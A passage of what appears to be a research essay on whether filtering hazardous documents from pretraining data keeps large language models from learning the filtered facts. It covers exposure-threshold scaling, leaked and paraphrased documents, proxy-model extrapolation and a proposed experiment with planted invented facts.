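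More text can also help a model learn rare material. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) compared language models trained on 10 million and 100 million words. The models trained on the larger corpus did better on words that appeared the same small number of times, even though those words made up only a tenth as much of the text. A model that knows more about the language can presumably learn more from each occurrence. Longer training may also help, since *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* found that models memorize new sequences faster as training goes on. However, both *LongTail-Swap* corpora were tiny, and a model that has already trained on a trillion tokens has much less to gain from more text.

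### Where 20 documents in 10 trillion tokens fall

The developer's 20 exposures in 10 trillion tokens amount to 0.002 per billion. The 70-million-parameter model began to learn biographies at roughly 9 per billion, which is 4,500 times as frequent. Under the fitted law, the threshold falls to 0.002 when the model is larger by a factor of

4,500^(1/1.152) ≈ 1,500

This gives about 100 billion parameters. The one-billion-parameter proxy would need about 0.4 exposures per billion, or some 4,200 documents in the same corpus, so it would learn nothing from 20. The full model, with a trillion parameters, would be well above the threshold. The answer changes a great deal with the exponent:

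| Exponent | Size at which 20 documents reach the threshold | Documents the proxy needs | Documents the full model needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.283 (from loss on web text) | 50 billion | 3,000 | 0.4 |
| 1.152 (fitted) | 100 billion | 4,200 | 1.5 |
| 0.95 (60% accuracy in two models) | 490 billion | 7,200 | 10 |
| 0.7 (start of learning in two models) | 12 trillion | 14,000 | 110 |

The full model is above the threshold for three of the four exponents and below it for the fourth. The proxy is far below the threshold for all four.

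The extrapolation has other weaknesses. In the experiment behind the law, the rarest biographies appeared roughly 0.4 times per billion tokens, so 0.002 is about 200 times lower than any frequency tested. The estimate also starts from 9 exposures per billion, which gave the small model only 7% accuracy, while the law concerns 80%. The small model would need about 22 per billion to reach 80%, which raises the fitted estimate from 100 billion parameters to about 230 billion.

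The top two rows of the last column also show where the law must break down, since a single document, or less than half of one, can't be enough for 80% accuracy on open questions. The law assumes that the model has trained long enough to store whatever is worth storing, and 20 exposures may be too few for that. A model with a trillion parameters probably has enough capacity to learn a leaked fact, but it could still fail to if it learns too little from each exposure or forgets too much between them.

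If the fitted exponent is right, dilution takes a lot of extra training for the protection it gives. With five times as much harmless text, the frequency of 20 documents would fall to 0.0004 per billion, and the model size at which they reach the threshold would rise from 100 billion to about 420 billion parameters, which is still smaller than the full model. Raising the filter's recall from 98% to 99.6% would lower the frequency by the same amount without any extra training.

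### Copies, paraphrases and upsampling

The figure of 20 exposures assumes that the model trains on each leaked document once, which is often untrue. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) notes that developers have used up the best public text and now train on it several times, and that deduplicated corpora still contain near-duplicates and paraphrased templates. Developers also upsample sources they value, repeating them more often than the rest. The table below applies the fitted law to several such cases.

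| Case | Exposures per fact | Exposures per billion tokens | Size at which the fact reaches the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 documents, one pass through 10 trillion tokens | 20 | 0.002 | 100 billion |
| Four passes through the whole corpus | 80 | 0.002 | 100 billion |
| Five near-copies of each document | 100 | 0.01 | 26 billion |
| Tenfold upsampling of the source | 200 | 0.02 | 14 billion |
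| A fact the filter handles badly, with 300 documents | 300 | 0.03 | 10 billion |

Repeating the whole corpus raises the number of times a model sees the leaked documents but not their share of the training data. This would not help a model that is too small to learn the fact, as in the 512-billion-token run. It could help the full model a great deal, since that model is more likely to have seen the fact too few times. Near-copies and upsampling raise both the number and the share, so they make a leak worse whichever one matters.

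Paraphrases are harder to count because their effect seems to depend on model size. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* compared a document's gradients with those of a reworded or translated version. In small models, their similarity depended largely on surface features such as language and capitalization. In more capable models, texts with the same meaning produced more similar gradients. Twenty differently worded documents about the Port Ansel bell might therefore affect a small model almost like twenty unrelated texts, and a large model more like twenty copies of one text. If so, the same leak gives the full model a higher effective number of exposures than the proxy.

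Wei and colleagues found a difference in this direction among their models trained on paraphrased biographies. The 8-billion-parameter model could produce some of the personal details, while the 1-billion-parameter model could not, although it could often pick them from a list. When trained on paraphrased test questions instead, models of both sizes scored at chance on the original multiple-choice versions. But an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount of text without the inserted questions scored only 28% on that benchmark, so these models may have been unable to handle the format.

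Other studies disagree about how much paraphrasing helps models learn facts. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) notes this disagreement and cites an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li in which paraphrasing raised recall of invented biographies from 9.7% to 96.6%. Chang and colleagues, however, found that exact copies and paraphrases left similar gains by the end of their run. Allen-Zhu and Li's models trained only on biographies, so they had little chance to learn from other text that the same fact can be put in many ways. A model that trains mostly on web text may depend less on paraphrases of each fact.

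Adding a small amount of text that states facts briefly can greatly increase how many facts a model learns. Gu and colleagues continued training a 410-million-parameter model on real Wikipedia biographies of about 275,000 people, then added compressed records that gave only a name, birth date and occupation. Records equal to 10% of the biographies' tokens roughly doubled how often each fact appeared, and the model learned four times as many facts. Records equal to 30% roughly tripled the frequency, and it learned 20 times as many. When a fact is just below the threshold for being learned, a small increase in frequency can therefore make a very large difference to whether the model learns it. A table row or figure caption that states a hazardous fact could provide such an increase, and it could pass the keyword filter in *Deep Ignorance*, which keeps any document with fewer than two listed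 terms.

Developers now also use language models to rewrite valuable text in several versions before training. If they filter first and then rewrite what remains, ten rewrites of each leaked document would turn 20 exposures into 220, in varied wording, with almost no change in the size of the corpus. Filtering again after the rewriting would catch some of these, but a classifier that missed the original may well miss the rewrites too. Developers can reduce the risk by using the strictest threshold on the sources they plan to repeat or rewrite most, which are often scientific papers and textbooks.

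## What a small filtered model's ignorance says about a larger model

The developer's proxy, with one billion parameters, answered none of the 100 open questions about hazardous facts correctly. The filter may have removed every document that states these facts. Some documents may have leaked through, but stated the facts too few times for a model of that size to learn them. Or the proxy may have learned some of the facts without the test revealing it. Only the first explanation would be reassuring about the full model, which trains on the same documents with a thousand times as many parameters.

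### Why the proxy might score zero

The developer can check fairly directly whether the facts are absent from the corpus, because they know the 100 answers and searching for a known answer is much easier than recognizing hazardous text in general. Gu and colleagues did this for trivia questions in *NanoKnow*. The developer could delete any matches, but such a search would miss some translations and odd wordings, so finding nothing wouldn't prove that a fact is absent. It also can't cover facts that the developer hasn't thought to list.

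If the search finds some documents, there may be too few of them to reach the proxy's exposure threshold. To test this, the developer could retrain the proxy with each of those documents repeated 50 times. If it then answers correctly, the documents contain what a model needs, but the original mixture had too few of them for the proxy. Training the proxy for longer on the same mixture cannot replace this test because, as *Why Larger Models Learn More* argues, a small model does not learn some of what a larger one does, however long it trains.

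Researchers can also compare the probability the proxy assigns to the right answer with the probability assigned by a similar model that never trained on the leaked documents. If the proxy's probability were slightly but consistently higher, that would mean it has begun to learn the facts, even though it can't yet answer questions about them.

The test may also be flawed, for instance if the proxy can't answer even with the document in its prompt. Strict grading can hide knowledge too. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?*, models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters learned facts from a single repeated statement, and they scored 26 to 28 points higher under lenient grading than under strict. Their answers were often nearly correct when a question required applying a fact or combining it with something else. A nearly correct answer about the note of the Port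 Ansel bell is still wrong, but an approximate quantity could be good enough for a hazardous method.

### How well small models predict memorization in larger ones

Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, studied a problem much like the developer's. They imagined an engineer who wants to know, before paying for a large model, whether it will memorize certain undesirable passages. They used the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same text in the same order. They counted a passage as memorized if a model, given 32 tokens from it, reproduced the next 32 exactly.

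Each smaller model serves as a predictor of the largest, which has 12 billion parameters. Precision is the share of the smaller model's memorized passages that the largest model also memorized. In this table, recall is the share of the largest model's memorized passages that the smaller model also memorized.

| Smaller model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.956 | 0.197 |
| 160M | 0.948 | 0.289 |
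| 410M | 0.940 | 0.401 |
| 1.0B | 0.931 | 0.512 |
| 1.4B | 0.926 | 0.554 |
| 2.8B | 0.909 | 0.658 |
| 6.9B | 0.884 | 0.795 |

A large model will almost certainly memorize any passage that a small model has memorized, but it may also memorize passages the small model hasn't, and Biderman and colleagues advise against using small models to predict what large ones memorize. Recall, the share of the large model's memorized passages that the small model has also memorized, falls by about 0.3 for each tenfold gap in size. On that trend it would be near zero at the developer's thousandfold gap, though the largest gap in the table is about 170-fold.

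Dividing recall by precision gives the number of passages each model memorized as a fraction of the number the largest model memorized. The 70-million-parameter model memorized about 21% as many, so its recall could not have exceeded about 0.21 even with perfect precision. Its predictions failed almost entirely because it memorized far fewer passages, rather than different ones.

The recall figures may overstate the developer's problem. They are calculated over passages that the large model memorized, whereas the developer needs to know about facts that the small model missed. Models of any size fail to memorize most passages in a corpus, so a large model usually misses what a small one misses. In Carlini and colleagues' random sample, the memorized share rose from 4% for the smallest model to 7% for the largest. If the largest model memorized everything the smallest did, it also memorized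 about 3% of the passages that the smallest missed. That rate is low for ordinary text, but learning 3 of every 100 hazardous facts that the small model missed might be enough to matter.

Biderman and colleagues also tried to predict what the final 12-billion-parameter model would memorize from its partly trained versions. Recall was 0.50 after about a sixth of the training and passed 0.9 only after about 86%. They suggested placing undesirable passages early in training to get a quicker warning, because earlier experiments had found that a passage's position didn't affect memorization. As *Position* recounts, later work with better methods found that models memorize late passages more. If a trial put the hazardous documents first, the model would therefore have the most time to forget them, and the trial could understate the danger.

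*Position*, which Biderman co-wrote, describes the original prediction problem as still open. It also asks whether models with limited capacity can safely train on data that larger models would memorize. A similar question arises when a proxy is used to draw conclusions about its full model.

The most direct successor, *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, gets better predictions by observing the model of interest early in its training. For each Pythia model, the researchers took 128 passages, half of which the finished model had memorized. They combined the loss on each passage with measures of how training on that passage and on other text affected that loss. About 7% of the way through training, this predicted memorization with 88% accuracy in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, compared with 77% from the loss alone. In the 1-billion-parameter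 model, the loss alone reached 84%. Loss is less useful in larger models because they also predict unmemorized passages fairly well. Like Tirumala and colleagues, the researchers found that larger models forget less, but their results contradict the earlier finding that larger models memorize faster.

This method would be of little use for a leak. If both models train on the same text, 7% of the full run takes as much compute as training 70 proxies. By that point, a fact with 20 leaked documents would have appeared only once or twice, so the model would not yet have seen most of the documents it could learn the fact from. These studies also measure verbatim memorization, and nobody has published a comparable table for facts.

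### When some facts leak much more than others

Filters do not miss documents at random, so when an average of 20 documents per fact leak through, very few facts may have close to 20 leaked documents. The table gives an invented but plausible distribution, again assuming 100 facts with 1,000 documents each and an overall filter recall of 98%.

| Leaked documents per fact | Number of facts | Leaked documents in total | Filter recall for these facts |
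|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 99.8% |
| 5 | 15 | 75 | 99.5% |
| 15 | 10 | 150 | 98.5% |
| 65 | 5 | 325 | 93.5% |
| 200 | 4 | 800 | 80% |
| 600 | 1 | 600 | 40% |

Eighty of the facts keep five documents or fewer, while five facts account for 1,400 of the 2,000 leaked documents.

The rows below assume that a model learns a fact once the number of documents containing it reaches the model's exposure threshold. The thresholds are also assumptions. In each row, the full model's threshold is a thirtieth of the proxy's, roughly what P^(−0.5) scaling implies for a thousandfold difference in size.

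| Assumed thresholds | Proxy's threshold | Full model's threshold | Facts the proxy learns | Facts the full model learns | Full model, if every fact had 20 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 | 3 | 5 | 35 | 100 |
| Middle | 300 | 10 | 1 | 20 | 100 |
| High | 3,000 | 100 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Under the low and middle assumptions, the full model learns far fewer facts than it would from an even leak, because most facts have too few documents. Under the high assumption, it learns five facts that it would not have learned from an even leak. Real thresholds may be less sharp. If the full model had even a 5% chance of learning each of the 40 facts with two or five documents, it would learn roughly two of them on average.

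An uneven leak also makes the proxy more informative. If every fact has 20 documents, a score of zero shows only that the proxy's threshold is above 20. With the uneven leak, one fact has 600 documents and the proxy hasn't learned it, so its threshold is above 600. The slopes considered earlier would put the full model's threshold 4, 32 or 95 times lower, so it would learn at most 5, 10 or 20 of the facts, respectively. The developer has to know how many documents leaked for each fact to calculate such a limit, which is another reason to search for leaked documents.

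The test has to be able to detect a single learned fact, though. On 100 four-option questions, even five learned facts would raise the expected score only from 25% to about 29%, which is less than one standard error. The developer would need to ask open-ended questions and check the answers one by one, starting with the facts that leaked most.

Removing the most leaked facts helps less than the document counts suggest. If the developer deleted all 1,400 documents about the top five facts, the number of leaked documents would fall by 70%, but under the low assumption the full model would still learn 30 of the 35 facts. A second defense built on the same classifier may also miss the remaining documents. *DETER*, which also trains its model to suppress medical knowledge, notes that classifier errors affect both the filtering and the suppression.

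### Whether scattered facts add up to a capability

A model that has learned 20 of the 100 facts may be no help with a method that requires eight particular ones. But the leaked documents may explain several of the method's steps together, and the person asking may already know the rest.

A model also has to combine the facts, and language models are bad at this without writing out their reasoning. In a newer part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu gave models three people's birth years, three statements that another person was born in the same year as one of them, and a question about one of those other people. Even models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did not reliably beat chance. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar weakness with facts stored in a model's parameters. Models that had learned two facts could combine them reliably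 only when the second fact fitted the patterns of the training examples. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) found that models can learn to combine facts this way, but only from a lot of training data.

These failures offer little protection in practice, because current models usually write out their reasoning. This lets them retrieve one fact, write it down, and use it to find the next.

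#### Working out facts that no document states

A larger model might also infer a hazardous fact from legitimate science, even if the filter has removed every document that states it. Whether it can depends on the fact. A model that knew some acoustics could estimate the note of the Port Ansel bell if the training data gave the bell's dimensions and metal, but no model could work out who cast the bell from documents about other things.

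*Connecting the Dots* (2024), which was motivated by the censoring of hazardous knowledge, tested for this kind of inference. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance between a known city and a place with a made-up name, such as "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometers from the place, and none of the statements identified it. When the researchers asked for the place's real name, the model gave the right city 56% of the time, without writing out any reasoning. It also assigned 57% probability on average to the correct local food when the other options came from neighboring countries.

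The model had apparently worked out the location during training. A model without this training essentially failed when the researchers put up to 200 of the statements into its prompt. They compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 on four of their five tasks, and GPT-4 did better on all four. They caution that the two models may differ in more than size.

If the ability to infer facts that no document states grows with model size, tests on a small proxy could mislead a developer even when the filter is perfect. The proxy would reproduce none of the filtered facts, while the full model would infer some of them. The developer could not foresee this from the number of leaked documents or the proxy's exposure threshold.

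The experiment was much easier than inferring a hazardous method, however. The model trained on about 5,000 statements about each place, all in one narrow format, and a few accurate distances are enough to fix a point on the globe. Evidence about a laboratory method would be scattered among trillions of unrelated tokens and might fit many procedures, only one of which works. People often needed experiments to find out which. The researchers called the ability unreliable and thought 2024 models were unlikely to show it in safety-relevant settings. Models have improved a lot since then, but the evidence for this kind of inference still comes mostly from artificial tasks. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes several more of these tasks, including one in which models could state what behavior their training examples had taught them.

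Image generators are a looser comparison. *No Safe Dose* (2026) found that models still produced some unsafe images after training only on images labeled safe. The paper attributes this mainly to the models' ability to compose unsafe images from safe parts, because a majority vote labeled only 1.0% of the 7.85 million training images unsafe. But 1.0% is 78,500 images, a large leak by the standards of the running example. Composing a picture from familiar objects is also quite different from discovering which laboratory procedure works.

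*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as an open question whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from harmless data in realistic settings, and how this changes with scale. It also cites Wallace and colleagues, who found in a 2025 test that filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. The larger version of gpt-oss has about 120 billion parameters, many times more than the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*. We would expect this result if filters fail at larger sizes, but a difference in how much the filters removed could explain it equally well, and developers disclose too little for a fair comparison.

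#### Search tools

In the running example, a model with a search tool could read any of the 100,000 hazardous documents still online, rather than relying only on what it learned from the 2,000 that leaked. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, so the facts stored in a model's parameters may matter less as models do more of their own research.

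However, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that human experts find answers on the web more effectively than other people do, and suggests that the same may be true of models. A model that knows little about a hazardous subject may not know which terms to search for, or may fail to notice that a source is wrong. According to the paper, nobody has directly compared large models with and without such knowledge on realistic tasks that involve search. If stored knowledge does improve searching, even a few scattered facts could be useful starting points. A company can monitor or block a model's searches if it runs the model on its own servers, but not once users run the model themselves.

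### An experiment with planted facts

Researchers could settle much of the disagreement about exposure thresholds by planting harmless invented facts in a filtered corpus and training models of several sizes on it. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with real facts in *How to inject knowledge efficiently?*. They took 28,108 facts from Wikidata and filtered a web corpus to remove every paragraph that mentioned all the parts of any one fact, leaving 58 billion tokens. They then inserted between 10 and 10,000 copies of each fact and trained models of seven sizes, from 137 million to 3 billion parameters. For any given number of copies, larger models chose the right answer from four options more often.

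Beyond a certain number of copies, accuracy fell again. Lv and colleagues fitted it with

P(F) = a · F^b · e^(−cF)

where F is the number of copies and a, b and c are constants for each model. Accuracy peaks at F = b/c, and the peak came at fewer copies in larger models. In corpora of 75 billion and 100 billion tokens, it came at more copies, as one would expect if extra text dilutes the facts.

The peak marks the point at which more copies start to do harm, so it is not an exposure threshold. With 10,000 copies of every fact, the corpus contained 281 million inserted sentences, or around 5% of its tokens if each sentence was about ten tokens long, which is far more than any leak would add. The smallest dose was 10 copies, so the experiment can't show what a model learns from two or five. Because the team removed only exact wordings, paraphrases of the facts may have stayed in the corpus.

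An experiment designed to study leaks would need smaller doses, a wider range of model sizes and open-ended questions. For example, researchers could write 1,600 invented facts about harbors and randomly assign 200 of them to each of eight doses: 0, 1, 3, 10, 20, 50, 200 and 1,000 documents per fact. The facts with no documents would show how often each model guesses correctly. At 300 tokens per document, the documents would total about 77 million tokens, less than 0.04% of a 200-billion-token corpus. *FictionalQA* (2025) provides a dataset of invented facts that could be a starting point, although fiction made up 5% of the training samples in its own experiments, far more than any leak would.

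The planted documents should resemble those that real filters miss. The researchers could train a classifier to recognize writing about the invented harbors, then plant only documents that it misses, including translations and passages inside longer texts. For some facts, they could plant only clues, such as a bell's dimensions and metal, to test whether larger models are better at working out what the filter removed.

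They would then train at least four models on the same text in the same order, with perhaps 0.3, 1.5, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Like Christoph and colleagues, they could fit a curve to each model's results. A suitable formula for accuracy after x exposures is

A(x) = g + (1 − g) · x^s / (x^s + T^s)

where g is the model's accuracy on facts with no documents, s is the steepness of the curve, and T is the exposure threshold, at which accuracy is halfway between g and 100%. Fitting the four thresholds with T ∝ P^(−b) gives the slope b. Here are two invented results:

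| | 0.3B | 1.5B | 7B | 30B | Predicted for 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep slope, b = 0.5 | 300 | 130 | 62 | 30 | 5 |
| Shallow slope, b = 0.2 | 300 | 220 | 160 | 120 | 60 |

The steep slope would support the view that larger models need far fewer documents, since a model with a trillion parameters would easily learn a fact from 20. With the shallow slope, 20 documents would be too few even at that size, which would support the view that the rarest facts stay unlearned. The support for that view would be stronger still if the threshold stopped falling altogether, for instance at 50 exposures. If each measured threshold were accurate to within about 30%, the prediction for a trillion parameters would be accurate to within a factor of about two, provided the line stayed straight.

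The same models would also test whether filtering works better as models grow. The facts with 1,000 documents represent an unfiltered corpus, and those with 20 represent the same corpus after a filter with 98% recall. Filtering would work better in the sense that matters for safety if larger models knew more of the first group while their accuracy on the second stayed close to guessing. If accuracy on the second group also rose, the gap between the groups would eventually have to close, which is the U-shaped pattern that Rathi and Radford warn about.

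The researchers could retrain the three smaller models on a trillion tokens with the same planted documents to test whether the number of documents or their share of the training data matters. The thresholds would stay the same if only the number matters, and would be five times as high if only the share does.

Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. By that formula, the four models trained on 200 billion tokens would together take about twice as much compute as one of the *Deep Ignorance* models, and the three longer runs would add slightly more than that. This is expensive for a university but cheap for a company that trains frontier models.

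Such a company could also plant the facts in the full model's training data at almost no extra cost. It could then measure the full model's exposure threshold directly instead of extrapolating from smaller models. The result would come too late to improve that model's filter, but in time to inform the decision about whether to release its weights.
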